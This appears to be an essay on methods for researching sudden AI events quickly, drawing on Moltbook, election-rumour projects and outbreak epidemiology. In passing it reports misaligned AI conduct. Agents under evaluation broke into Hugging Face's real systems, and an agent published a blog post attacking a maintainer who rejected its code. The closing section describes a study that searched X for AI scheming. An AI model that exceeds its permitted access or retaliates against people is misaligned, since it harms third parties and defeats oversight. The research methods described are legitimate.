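# Rapid Research on Sudden AI Events: Collecting Data, Preserving Evidence and Publishing Within Days

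## Why sudden AI events are hard to study in time

Rapid research on AI means collecting, analysing and publishing evidence about a system while the event that drew attention to it is still unfolding. In practice, this period lasts from a few hours to a few weeks. Researchers usually study a deployment phenomenon, which is behaviour that appears once an AI system is in real use, whether or not its makers saw anything like it in testing. Most of these systems are built on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to input from a user or another program. An agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools, such as a browser, an email account or a command line, over many steps with little or no human input between them.

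The social network Moltbook went from nothing to worldwide news in under a week. Matt Schlicht, a technology entrepreneur, launched it on 28 January 2026 as a forum in the style of Reddit where only agents could post and humans could only read. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, counted 44 posts for that day, about 400 for the next and about 7,400 for 30 January. Registrations ran far ahead of posts. More than 150,000 agents had signed up within 72 hours, according to Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*. On the fifth day the site claimed 1.5 million, a number that appears in Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, and by 4 February Dobuski (2026), in *An AI-only social network now has more than 1.6M 'users.'*, had it above 1.6 million. (Holtz found only 6,159 agents that had posted or commented by the morning of 31 January, and the security firm Wiz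 traced the 1.5 million accounts to about 17,000 people, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*.)

Screenshots spread faster than the site itself. In them, agents appeared to claim consciousness, found a religion about crustaceans and plan a language that humans could not read. Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity", the supposed point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. Then, according to Li (2026), a security breach took the site down for about 44 hours. Researchers were already writing about the site, and Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dated their preprint, a paper made public before peer review, 2 February in *Humans welcome to observe*. Li had a version based on 91,792 posts ready on 7 February and one based on 226,938 posts on 12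 February. Greyling, who works for the AI vendor Kore.ai, counted seventeen preprints about Moltbook from February alone.

### Three kinds of event

For a researcher, what mostly separates one sudden AI event from another is who holds the evidence. On that basis there are three kinds.

When a model changes or misbehaves, anyone with an account can test it until the company alters it. Finding out what it did for other users is harder, because most conversations with a model are private. On 9 January 2026, for example, xAI restricted image generation by its model Grok to paying users after people had used it to make sexually explicit deepfakes. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day.

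A sudden AI event can be the launch of a new platform, such as Moltbook on 28 January 2026. Nearly all the activity on such a platform is public, and a program can copy it in bulk, but researchers can't see who set up the accounts.

Something can also go wrong inside a company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is a slight stretch to call this a deployment phenomenon, since the agents were being tested, but they broke into real systems that belonged to someone else. The companies involved hold almost all the records of such an incident, and outsiders see only what those companies choose to show unless a court or regulator compels them to release more.

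The kinds overlap. Moltbook was a new platform and also, within days, a security incident with its own private evidence.

### What the evidence consists of

Researchers get most data on a public platform through an API, the interface a program uses to request data or model output from a service. Moltbook's agents posted through an API, and researchers used it to read the site. Holtz opened an account only to get the key the API required, never posted or commented from it, and on 31 January used the key to download posts, comments, communities and agent profiles. Other teams did much the same separately, and *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists five datasets besides its own.

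Moltbook's API provided the finished posts. An agent's transcript is a fuller record of its behaviour, containing the inputs of one run, the agent's written reasoning, its actions and their results. Many of the agents used OpenClaw, a free program that runs on its owner's computer, so any transcripts that existed were mostly on thousands of private machines. Manik and Wang (2026) list this among the limitations of *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*. They could see that a post contained instructions, but they could not see the agents' reasoning or tool use, or tell whether any other agent had carried out the instructions.

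The model behind an event can also become unavailable. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers produced by training. If a developer publishes them (open weights), anyone can download a copy and run the same model a year later. If the developer keeps them private (closed weights), outsiders can reach the model only through the company's own service, where the company may change or withdraw it on any day. Anyone who did not save the model's answers then has nothing to study. OpenClaw's code is open, but Claude, the Anthropic model that powered many of the agents on Moltbook according to Platformer, has closed weights. Researchers can therefore rebuild the software around one of those agents at any time, but they can use the version of Claude that wrote its posts only for as long as Anthropic offers it.

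### The timing problem

The event is short. In Holtz's data, 98 per cent of Moltbook's communities were created on one day, 30 January, and Jiang and colleagues counted 6,985 new ones in one hour that evening. A team that heard about Moltbook over the weekend and met on Monday to discuss a study would already have missed the period it most wanted to watch live.

Evidence can be lost even faster, through alteration as well as deletion. Huamani reported that Gal Nagli, head of threat exposure at Wiz, had found a flaw that let an outsider edit any existing Moltbook post. Until Moltbook fixed it, a post might not have matched what its author wrote, and even an early copy cannot rule out an earlier edit. The population of agents changed too. According to Li, the restart on 3 February cancelled every agent's login and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, so the accounts active afterwards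 were those whose owners had noticed and done so. Later in February Moltbook added a puzzle meant to keep humans out, and on 10 March Meta bought the company. A researcher who began collecting data in April would have been studying the site after all these changes.

Public opinion formed within hours of the surge. Late on Friday 30 January, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote on X that a network of agents on this scale was unprecedented (Fortune, 2026). He also called Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" in a post quoting screenshots that Platformer found were fake. He later called it a "dumpster fire". By 3 February, the press was already looking back on a week of headlines about robot rebellion. One headline, quoted by Fortune (2026), described Moltbook as threatening a "total purge" of humanity.

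Ordinary research is too slow for sudden AI events. Getting a grant commonly takes half a year or more. An ethics board may need weeks, sometimes months, to approve a study involving people or their data, and peer review at a journal or conference takes months more. Ethics boards and reviewers catch real mistakes, but a researcher who takes these steps in the usual order will arrive long after the event. A peer-reviewed paper by Beltoft and colleagues on languages that Moltbook's agents had proposed appeared in conference proceedings on 11 October 2026, more than eight months after the launch and seven after the sale to Meta. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) instead posted a preprint, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, on 9 February and revised it on 7 October, by which time it covered more than 4 million posts.

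### Three tasks in the same hours

In the first days, a team has to collect records before they change, preserve them so that outsiders can later trust them, and publish something before a false account becomes accepted. The same few people usually do all three, so time spent on one task is lost to the others. While they spend an afternoon documenting exactly when and how each file arrived, nobody is checking whether data collection has stalled. If they publish on day three, they have to leave out checks they could have done by day ten.

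Jiang and colleagues worked very quickly. Their data end at midnight on 31 January and their preprint is dated 2 February. Two annotators labelled a random sample of 381 posts by topic and by how harmful they were. On a trial batch their agreement about harm was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They rewrote the instructions and reached 0.75. A language model then labelled the whole set of about 44,000 posts, after matching the human labels 91.86 per cent of the time on the sample. This is respectable work for the time available, but if the same error rate holds across the full set, roughly 3,600 posts are mislabelled, and the worst category, "malicious", contains only 633. A random sample of 381 would include about five malicious posts, far too few to show how well the model recognises them. The broad picture of what agents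 talked about is probably safe, but the figures for the rarest and most alarming posts need more checking than two days allow.

Results can also change with longer observation, even when no one has made a mistake. Li judges accounts by how regularly they post, which requires at least five posts from each. When Li extended the observation window to fourteen days, some accounts that had looked regular over a shorter period turned out not to be, which more staff in the first week would not have revealed. This was one of two reasons the later results differed from the preliminary ones.

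### What "reliable" means at this speed

A finding published within days can't be final, so calling it reliable can only mean that it is true as stated, its authors show how uncertain it is, and other people can check it.

Holtz reported that 93.5 per cent of comments had received no reply in data covering the platform's first three and a half days. The figure reached the press by 2 February, when Lichtenberg (2026), in *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box*, gave it as the share of agents' remarks that "go unanswered", without mentioning the period it covered. Up to half of those comments were less than twelve hours old when Holtz collected them, so some may have received a reply later. Probably not many did, since the typical post that received any comment got its first within half a minute. Holtz's statement is correct even if more replies came later, but the press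 version was a guess that the share would stay the same.

Manik and Wang searched 39,026 posts from a public archive for instruction words such as "run" and "should" and found them in 7,173, or 18.4 per cent. Anyone can repeat that count. They also wrote that the archive "contains no human-generated content", and concluded that agents were challenging one another's risky advice without human oversight. Wiz then showed that people could post as agents and that nobody could tell the difference afterwards. This doesn't affect the count, but the conclusion now depends on the assumption that agents wrote the posts, which the data cannot support.

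Researchers can show uncertainty simply by declining to choose between explanations. Holtz found phrases repeated tens of thousands of times and wrote that, without further analysis, it was difficult to say whether they were coordinated spam or models stuck in a loop. Readers lose very little when the question is left open, and a later team with better data can work on it.

Even plain facts need checking, because they quickly become unclear. Jiang and colleagues date Moltbook's launch to 27 January, a day earlier than most accounts, and Holtz's data do contain a single post from that day. Four weeks after the launch, Tran (2026) wrote in *Lessons from Moltbook* that the site reached 1.5 million accounts after roughly two weeks, although Platformer had reported that number on day five. Li gives both 31 January and 1 February as the day the site went down. A restart on 3 February after about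 44 hours fits only the later date, unless two time zones were mixed up. Jiang and colleagues also print a screenshot of the site from 2 February, during the supposed shutdown, which suggests that people could still read Moltbook for at least part of the time that agents could not use it. The shutdown's timing and extent matter because Li uses it to test a method for telling human activity from automatic activity. Readers can spot the problem only because both papers date what they report.

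### Older fields with the same problem

Epidemiologists have worked under these conditions for far longer. Outbreak investigators arrive while people are still falling ill, define what will count as a case, and start counting before they know the cause. Disaster researchers try to reach the site of a flood or an earthquake before crews clear the debris and survivors' memories mix with the news coverage. Teams in some fields prepare a sleeping protocol, a study plan they write before any emergency, with ethics approval where possible, and activate when one comes. More recently, laboratories that track election rumours have learned to post short findings, labelled as provisional, on the day a claim spreads.

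Their methods carry over to AI fairly well, with one large difference. A company can withdraw a closed model overnight and release a corrected version, which nobody can do with a virus. The company often has good reason to do this, but the fix that stops the harm also removes researchers' access to the faulty version.

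## Teams, money and approvals arranged before the event

A sudden AI event may last only a few days, which is too short a time to hire staff, win a grant and get ethical approval. A team that wants to study the event as it happens has to arrange most of this beforehand, without knowing what the event will be.

The best documented team of this kind ran the Election Rumor Research Project in 2024 at the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public. It looked for rumours about voting on social media, analysed them and published the results while the rumours were still spreading. In *Being Sensemakers*, Tomson, Starbird and colleagues (2025) describe how the project worked, drawing on their own experience and more than 20 hours of interviews with 19 people involved. They ran the project and want other universities to copy it, so their account of the daily routine is more credible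 than their praise for the results.

### How the Washington project worked

The project had 21 researchers. Eight were undergraduates, eight were graduate students and five were in charge: two professors answerable for the project as principal investigators, a research scientist, a postdoctoral researcher and a full-time research manager. Five full-time support staff handled press and publishing, money and hiring, software, data, and administration. They worked for the whole centre, so the project did not have to recruit them. Several students told the interviewers that the research manager was essential, because professors have too many other duties to make hour-by-hour decisions.

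The undergraduates started on 15 September, about seven weeks before the vote and later than the team wanted, but the core of the team had already practised. A small group worked during the primaries in the winter, and a planned shift covered the presidential debate in June. When a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July, the team put together shifts at short notice. This was the closest the project came to the conditions of a sudden AI event. The debate and the shooting exposed faults in how people logged and categorised posts, and the team changed its forms before the busy period began.

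Undergraduates searched for rumours in two-hour discovery shifts, normally two a day, each led by a graduate student. Most of them watched X through Brandwatch, a commercial monitoring tool, or scrolled through TikTok on accounts set up to resemble different kinds of user. X and Meta had cut off data access that the centre had relied on in earlier elections. At the end of each shift, the leader wrote a short memo on what the group had done and what was unfinished, and posted it in a chat channel that the whole team could read. Graduate students worked three-hour analysis shifts, also two a day, and began each by reading the latest memos.

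Everyone logged material in Notion, a program for shared notes and databases. Analysts linked each post, video or article, called an "artifact", to its rumour in a separate table. Students could invent new tags as they went, which suited unfamiliar material but left inconsistent labels and a lot of cleaning up after the election. Because people chose every item by hand, the database is a good source of examples but can't show how common a rumour was. A team studying a platform like Moltbook would need a bulk copy of the site for counting and a hand-picked collection like this one for reading.

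The scope rule was to log unverified claims about how US elections are run, whichever party they favoured, and to leave out ordinary political gossip. The training notes excluded Taylor Swift's endorsement but included rumours about her efforts to register voters. There were five categories:

- misleading information about how or when to vote
- content that might frighten people away from voting
- encouragement of fraud
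- unsupported claims that undermined confidence in the election
- threats to election workers

A student who was unsure asked the shift leader or logged the item for a later decision. In one hard case, Spanish-language posts claimed that Kamala Harris would commit fraud, as they alleged Venezuela's government had. The posts had little to do with American voting procedures, but the team's scope included claims that tied foreign election fraud to US elections.

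Many rumours were only mentioned in a weekly memo. A rumour could get a full analysis if it was spreading on several platforms, concerned a critical place such as a swing state, had powerful or well-known people behind it, was part of a breaking news event, or was new and seemed about to spread widely. Analysts then copied a template with sections for the background, where and how the rumour was spreading, whether and how it misled people, and graphs of its growth. Graduate students, the research manager, the communications director and at least one principal investigator read the draft to check the facts and graph labels and to find passages that someone might misread or use against the team.

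When it launched the project, the Center for an Informed Public (2024) set itself deadlines of two hours for a short note on what was known and what was uncertain, two days for an article on one rumour, and two weeks for a deeper study.

### One rumour from first sighting to follow-up

The team's work on overseas voting shows how far practice could differ from those targets. The Uniformed and Overseas Citizens Absentee Voting Act (UOCAVA) lets Americans abroad, including soldiers and their families, vote. In summer 2024, a graduate student making a calendar of voting deadlines marked the act as a likely subject of rumours. The research manager thought it too obscure to monitor, and the team left it out of its search terms.

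On Monday 23 September, Trump wrote on Truth Social that Democrats would use the act to cheat. An undergraduate on a discovery shift found a screenshot of his message posted on X, looked up the acronym and logged it. That afternoon, the graduate student who had flagged the act saw the entry, and the analysis shift opened a copy of the template. One student downloaded data to chart the spread, others collected more posts, and a law student studied the act. The research manager called an election-technology expert the team had known for years and an old teacher who had voted from abroad.

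They traced the rumour to an article of 6 September in *The Gateway Pundit*, a right-wing website, and found it partly true. Democrats were spending money to get Americans abroad to vote, and a party memo had put the number eligible at 9 million, far above government estimates. But the online form that the website presented as a loophole only starts an application, which local election officials then have to check.

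The Center for an Informed Public's *Examining rumors that Democrats are trying to commit voter fraud* came out on 1 October, eight days after the first sighting of the rumors. Its main graph stops at 25 September, so the data work probably took two or three days, and legal questions and repeated editing probably took most of the rest. Despite this review, the team later had to add a clarification about how overseas voters prove their identity.

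Eight days was tolerable because the rumour lasted until the election. It would have been slow for Moltbook, which shut down and restarted within days of its surge. A team studying Moltbook would have had to rely on the two-hour note and leave the long article until later.

After publishing its first post, the team added UOCAVA to its searches. The Republican National Committee sued over overseas ballots in Michigan and North Carolina, and the team wrote a second post about the lawsuits. On 28 October a weekly memo addressed a resurfaced video about Iranian hackers that had already been debunked. The team could do this quickly because several members remembered the video from earlier elections. Tomson and colleagues also credit the first post with alerting legal groups, one of which published its own explainer on 18 October. They may be right, but an explainer published 17 days after the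 post is weak evidence that the post alerted anyone.

### Why the team wrote "rumour"

In its earlier work, the Center for an Informed Public used "misinformation" for false or misleading claims and "disinformation" for those spread to deceive. By 2024 it had settled on "rumour", meaning a claim nobody has yet verified. It gave three reasons. Researchers can write about a rumour before they know whether it is true, partly true or false. Even a false rumour may reveal a real confusion that officials should clear up. Researchers can also draw on a long tradition of research on rumours.

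Tomson and colleagues add that calling something disinformation requires showing intent and often coordination, which a team can rarely do in a few days. A wrong accusation harms the people accused and spreads another false claim.

Some of the team's own students disliked the policy. One graduate student felt "very constrained" and thought it conflicted with a researcher's duty to the public. A staff member said that some of the material was "bullshit", because the people spreading it did not care whether it was true. They had a point, because if a team has good evidence of an organised campaign and still writes "rumour", readers will think the matter more innocent than it is. The project allowed the stronger word where the team could prove intent and coordination, but Tomson and colleagues do not say how much proof it required. A new team would do well to write down that threshold before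 an event, when nobody has a particular case to argue for.

The same problem comes up with AI, where people often dispute who or what produced the behaviour. If Manik and Wang had described their Moltbook data as "posts from agent accounts", without ruling out human authors, the description would have stayed true.

### A larger team with a ticket system

The centre had learned much of its method in a bigger operation. In 2020 it joined the Stanford Internet Observatory, the analytics company Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab in the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about the presidential election. According to *The Long Fuse* (2021), the partnership's own account, the four groups formed the partnership on 26 July, 100 days before the vote, and finished designing the workflow on 2 September. So four established organisations with a known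 deadline needed more than five weeks to prepare.

Up to 120 analysts worked in four-hour shifts of five to 20 people. Every suspicious item became a ticket in Jira, a task-tracking program, and moved through three tiers. Tier 1 analysts archived the content, decided whether it was in scope and looked for an existing fact-check. Senior analysts in tier 2 traced where the content came from and how far it had spread. Managers in tier 3 decided whether to alert a platform or an election office, publish something, keep watching or close the ticket.

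The partnership handled 639 in-scope tickets between 3 September and 19 November. Analysts logged 269 tickets in the 60 days to 1 November, or four to five a day, and then 240 in the next three days, or 80 a day. A team staffed for an average day could not have kept up during those three days, when the work mattered most. The partnership had planned for the surge by lengthening its working day from 12 hours to as many as 20 and calling in all its analysts for the last week.

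Managers or analysts tagged an outside organisation on 363 of the tickets. TikTok responded to 90 per cent of the tickets that tagged it, Google to 89, Twitter to 84 and Facebook to 76. These numbers cover only replies within the ticket system, so the true rates may be higher. Response times are harder to judge. The Election Integrity Partnership's chart shows the median time from the opening of a ticket to a platform's reply dropping substantially as election day approached, but no figures were printed with it. Managers also sometimes tagged the platform hours or even days after an analyst opened the ticket, so the times include the team's own delay as well as the platform's.

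Tickets also made it hard to follow a story that went quiet and then came back in many places at once, because an analyst might open a ticket for a single post. The partnership began sorting its tickets into larger narratives only on 30 November, after monitoring had ended. In 2024, linked tables of artifacts and rumours let analysts do that sorting as they worked. Jira's fixed steps helped four organisations hand work to each other, but the looser database is probably better for one small team in one place. Reporting content to platforms had helped make the partnership a political target, and the 2024 team stopped doing it.

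### Fast money

The Washington project received money from Microsoft, several foundations and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds research. NSF later cancelled its grant when it ended funding for misinformation research, so it was important that the project had other funders.

NSF's Rapid Response Research (RAPID) grants are for cases of "severe urgency" in which researchers may soon lose access to data or equipment. They cover events that people cause as well as natural ones. At a forum on the Los Angeles fires, Pauschke (2025) explained the procedure in *NSF RAPID Proposals*. An applicant finds the right NSF programme, sends its officer a short outline and waits for an email giving permission to submit a full proposal. The proposal must include that email and a project description of no more than five pages.

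NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) limits awards from 8 December 2025 to $300,000, including the university's overheads, and to one year. The $200,000 maximum given by Pauschke, an NSF programme director, is out of date. Recipients must also share the data behind a publication when it appears, unless they can justify an exception. A team holding other people's private messages would need an exception. NSF (2026) expects new guidance to replace the present rules in early 2027.

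It's less clear how long a decision takes. Almeida (2026), in *NSF Quietly Raised RAPID To $300,000 And EAGER To $400,000*, gives four to eight weeks and explains that the programme officer can decide without outside reviewers. But Almeida cites no source for those times, writes for a company that sells grant-writing software, and dates the higher limit a week later than NSF does. If the estimate is roughly right, a researcher who submitted a full proposal about Moltbook on 2 February 2026 would have had an answer between 2 and 30 March, about when Meta bought the site. RAPID money could have paid for analysis of data that someone had already saved, but it would have come too late to pay for data collection.

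Smaller grants can be paid sooner. For decades, the Natural Hazards Center at the University of Colorado Boulder has given quick-response awards, typically a few thousand dollars, to researchers who need to travel to a disaster area. In some years it has chosen proposals before any disaster happened, and the researchers left when one occurred that suited their proposal. An award of that size would cover storage and model use for the first week of work on an AI event, but not a salary.

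Funders can also make larger awards quickly. Fast Grants, which private donors set up in April 2020 for research on COVID-19, promised decisions within 48 hours on awards of $10,000 to $500,000.

### Approval in advance

Epidemic researchers dealt with slow approvals by writing sleeping protocols, study plans that are approved in advance and activated when an outbreak begins. After the influenza pandemic of 2009, the research network ISARIC and the World Health Organization prepared a general plan for studying patients with any severe new infection. It set out which patients to include, which samples to take and what to record, but left the disease unspecified. An English ethics committee approved the British version in 2013. Researchers activated it in January 2020 and recruited the first COVID-19 patients in early February. By 19 April they had data on more than 20,000 people in 208 hospitals.

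This worked because doctors could guess years ahead what they would want to know about a new infection. AI events differ more, and a single plan for all of them would probably be too vague for an ethics board to approve. Three short plans would be more realistic: one for a model that changes or misbehaves, one for a new public platform and one for an incident inside a company. Each would specify what the team would collect, who could see it, how long they would keep it and what they would do with personal details found by accident. The system's name and the dates would be left blank until an event happened, when the team would send them to the board in a short amendment.

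Some of the work may need little approval. Testing a model with questions the researchers wrote themselves involves no human subjects, and ethics boards in the United States often exempt studies of public posts or treat them as outside the rules. The board should still decide whether a study needs approval, and it can do so before an event. Agents' owners are research subjects if they are interviewed, so a team that might interview them should have the consent form and questions approved in advance.

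### What exists for AI events

RAPID's wording is broad enough to include AI. The grants office at Monmouth University lists cyber incidents among RAPID's uses, and a closed model that its maker is about to withdraw fits the rule about losing access. The applicant would still have to find a programme officer who agreed that the project qualified.

The UK government's AI Security Institute and the non-profit METR have permanent staff with the right skills. Both test advanced models, but much of their work depends on arrangements with the companies that make them, and neither exists mainly to watch for public events. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, relies largely on news reports, so somebody else has to save the original evidence.

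None of these does for AI what the Washington project did for elections. AI also has no well-known equivalent of the quick-response awards, though a private funder might well pay for a good proposal within days. The early research on Moltbook came from small groups and from single authors such as Holtz and Li.

### The smallest workable team

What follows is an inference from these models, since nobody has tested a team of this size on a series of AI events. Holtz and Li showed that one person can collect and analyse data from a whole platform. One person can't also test models, answer journalists and check the results with fresh eyes. Five people probably could:

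- a lead with the authority to start, stop and publish
- an engineer who collects and stores the data
- an analyst who reads posts and transcripts closely
- an analyst who runs the statistics and tests models
- an editor who keeps the log, writes the handover memos and deals with the press

The team would also need a lawyer it can call and a senior researcher who reviews every draft but stays out of the daily work. The lead could double as an analyst if necessary, but the reviewer should not have written any of the draft.

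The tools are ordinary: a shared database that links items to events, a chat channel, a template for short reports, secure storage, and prepaid accounts with the main AI companies. Two practice runs a year would reveal expired passwords and confusing forms, much as the June debate did for the Washington team.

Tomson and colleagues give no budget, so the cost is also an estimate. The table assumes average pay and benefits of $75 an hour and two events a year, each taking three weeks at 50 hours a week.

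| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer, half-time all year | 1,000 | $75,000 |
| Two practice runs of two days, five people | 160 | $12,000 |
| Two events, five people | 1,500 | $112,500 |
| Storage, subscriptions and model use | – | $20,000 |
| Total before overheads | 2,660 | $219,500 |

University overheads of 50 per cent would bring the total to about $330,000 a year. It could easily be a third higher or lower, depending mainly on how many of the five are students and whether the university already employs the engineer. The total excludes the reviewer and the lawyer, on the assumption that the university pays them anyway.

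A RAPID grant could cover the work on either event, at roughly $100,000 with overheads, if the university advanced the money while NSF decided on the application. It could not pay for practice runs or for an engineer to keep the tools working between events, because there would be no event to base an application on. A foundation or the university would have to cover those costs, which come to about $130,000 a year with overheads.

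## Noticing an event, defining it and deciding to respond

Even with staff, money and approvals in place, a team still has to decide whether an event has happened, usually from a few screenshots and a news story. Health departments make this decision often and have a routine for it. *Lesson 6*, a training chapter on outbreaks from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lists thirteen steps, from preparing for field work to communicating findings. The agency's current manual has ten, according to *Conducting a Field Investigation* (King, Bensyl and colleagues, 2025). Investigators change the order to suit the outbreak and often take several steps at once.

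### Confirming that something happened

An outbreak is more cases than expected in a given place or group over a given period, so an investigator has to know how many cases are normal. For a disease that doctors must report, health departments compare the current count with counts from recent weeks or from the same season in earlier years. An excess of reports may not be an outbreak. A new doctor may report more diligently, a laboratory may adopt a better test, publicity may make people look harder for cases, or the town may have grown. Investigators also verify the diagnosis by reviewing the laboratory results and, where they can, talking to a few patients.

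An AI researcher can verify the diagnosis by finding the original post or conversation, asking whoever reported it for the full exchange, and sending the same input to the same model. Showing an excess is harder because no public register records how models ordinarily behave. If users complain that a chatbot has become more flattering since Tuesday, researchers can check this only against answers saved before Tuesday. A team could collect such answers by asking the main models the same few hundred questions every week. A new platform has no earlier period for comparison, so the team can only show that the posts exist and count them.

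### Writing a case definition

A case definition is the written rule for what counts as an instance of the event. The CDC recommends simple, objective criteria, such as three or more loose bowel movements a day, restricted by time, place and person. Early diagnoses are uncertain, so many definitions have grades of certainty. In the Pan American Health Organization's definition of meningococcal disease, a sudden fever with a stiff neck or a similar sign makes a suspected case. Cloudy spinal fluid, or a link to a confirmed case during an epidemic, makes the case probable, and a positive laboratory test confirms it.

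Changing the definition of a case can change who counts as ill even when the total stays the same. In 1989, officials investigating a new disorder of the muscles and blood first required a count of at least 2,000 of a certain white blood cell per cubic millimetre. They later lowered this to 1,000 but also required disabling muscle pain. In a CDC exercise with seven patients, each definition gives four cases, but only three patients meet both.

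Here is an illustration for AI, with invented numbers. Screenshots suggest that agents on a site like Moltbook are calling for harm to humans. The team counts posts from the site's first four days that urge someone to kill or injure people, and leaves out posts that only quote or condemn such a call. It sets three grades:

- suspected: somebody has a screenshot of the post
- probable: the team can retrieve the post from the platform
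- confirmed: the team can retrieve the post and has evidence that no human dictated it, such as the agent's transcript and its owner's instructions

Screenshots of 30 posts are circulating. The team can retrieve 12 of the original posts. The other 18 may be fakes, or someone may have deleted the originals. A search of the whole site then turns up 48 more posts that nobody had noticed, bringing the number of retrieved posts to 60. The team writes to the owners of the agents behind all 60 and gets usable records for 14. According to these records, the owner had told the agent what to write in nine cases, and the agent wrote the post without being told to in the other five.

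| What the team counts | Posts |
|---|---|
| Suspected, probable and confirmed | 78 |
| Probable and confirmed | 60 |
| Confirmed only | 5 |

A journalist could accurately report any of these numbers, but each would give readers a very different impression. The five confirmed posts might also all come from one agent, so the team has to say whether it is counting posts or agents.

CDC warns investigators not to put the suspected cause into the case definition. If they think something in the west wing of a building made people ill, they shouldn't define a case as illness among people who worked in the west wing, because every case would then fit the theory. The confirmed grade in the illustration comes close to this mistake, since it excludes human dictation by definition. It suits a claim that agents made such calls unprompted. To find out how often humans dictated the posts, the team has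 to start from all 60 and keep the nine dictated ones. Even then, 14 sets of records would be weak evidence, because an owner who had dictated a threat would have a good reason not to reply.

Early in an investigation, CDC often favours a loose definition that includes every possible case, so that investigators can collect information while it is available. They tighten the definition later, when they are testing explanations and false positives could mislead them. For AIDS and SARS, investigators instead began with a narrow definition, to describe an unfamiliar disease accurately, and broadened it once they had a test. An AI team should use a loose definition when collecting data, because posts may vanish, but lead its report with the count from the strictest definition it can support and give the looser counts beside it.

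### Finding, listing and describing cases

The cases that raise an alarm are often few and untypical, so investigators look for others. In *Defining Field Epidemiology*, Goodman, Buehler and Mott describe how a nurse in Philadelphia phoned CDC on the morning of 2 August 1976 to report two people with severe respiratory illness who had been at the same American Legion convention. Investigators learned from local and state officials that 18 people who had attended were dead, and by that evening they had found another 71 cases of what became known as Legionnaires' disease. An AI team can search a bulk copy of a platform, which will give a fairer picture than screenshots that people shared because they were strange. If the conversations are private, the team can appeal for reports, though it will mostly hear about whatever its appeal describes.

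Investigators give each case a row in a table called a line listing. CDC's listing for the 2001 anthrax attacks has 22 rows, for 18 confirmed and four suspected cases. It records each case's dates of onset and diagnosis, state, age, occupation, test results and outcome. For an AI event, a row could hold the post's identifier, when the agent wrote it, how the team learned of it, the account, the model and software version if known, the grade, and the location of the saved copy.

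The next step is to describe the cases by time, place and person. For time, epidemiologists draw a bar chart of cases by date of onset. A steep rise and slower fall suggest that everyone was exposed to the same source at about the same time. A series of growing peaks suggests that patients infected one another, though few real outbreaks follow that pattern neatly. A faulty model update would probably produce the first shape, and agents copying each other's posts might produce the second. The chart should use the dates when the behaviour occurred, because the dates of screenshots show only when people became interested. In an AI event, "place" can be the platform, a community on it, or the product through which people reached the model, and "person" can be the model, its configuration and its owner.

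The chart can also suggest when the cause arose. In a 2001 hepatitis A outbreak in Massachusetts, investigators counted back from the cases by the disease's incubation period and arrived at early or mid-October, when an infected restaurant employee had been working. AI has no incubation period, but companies announce many of their updates, so if a rise begins within hours of a release, the team's first hypothesis can be that the release caused it.

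Epidemiologists test a hypothesis by comparing people who fell ill with similar people who didn't, and check the answer against laboratory results. An AI team can compare agents that called for harm with agents that joined the same day but didn't call for it, then try to reproduce the behaviour in the same model. Usually only the company or the site's owner can stop the behaviour, so the team should tell them what it has found before it tells the public.

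### How AI events come to notice

Most public records of AI incidents begin with a news story. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combined three large collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The combined set had 9,705 entries, each represented by one media article. The first two collections also accept reports from the public.

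The collections count different things. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Incident Database includes alleged harm and near misses, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. The paper also found no agreement on whether a fault that recurs in many deployments is one incident or many. The OECD's monitor records a study of nearly 700 cases as one entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

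*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) automates the work on a much larger scale. It draws on sources that include 674 million articles from one news archive, and uses a language model to pick out incidents and a second program to merge reports of the same incident. An article qualifies only if it identifies a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and a time or place. This rule makes merging more reliable but excludes the vague early reports that a rapid team most wants to see.

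### Searching public posts for scheming

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, tried to find incidents without waiting for journalists to report them. Their study of nearly 700 cases, *Scheming in the wild*, defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that conflict with what a system's developers or users intend. They searched X for posts containing evidence of such behaviour, either a screenshot or a link to a shared conversation.

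Their keyword search for 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, removed the plainly irrelevant ones and left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, then scored these from 0 to 9 for the strength of their evidence. To score 5, a post needed a transcript or screenshot in which misalignment or concealment looked more likely than an ordinary mistake. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

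That total depends heavily on the cut-off, because 516 of the incidents scored exactly 5. A cut-off of 6 would have left 182 incidents, 7 would have left 30, and 8 would have left one. In that incident, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and published a blog post attacking the human maintainer after he rejected the change.

False positives are the study's main problem. Only about one in 200 posts that passed the first filter also passed the second. That is to be expected when the first filter is loose, but it leaves nearly all the judgement to one model. The researchers checked Opus on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, and Opus scored 0.77 against their consensus. But the researchers had picked the 52 posts to include known examples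 and non-examples, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of the 698 incidents are false positives. Checking 100 random incidents by hand would have given a rough estimate in a few days.

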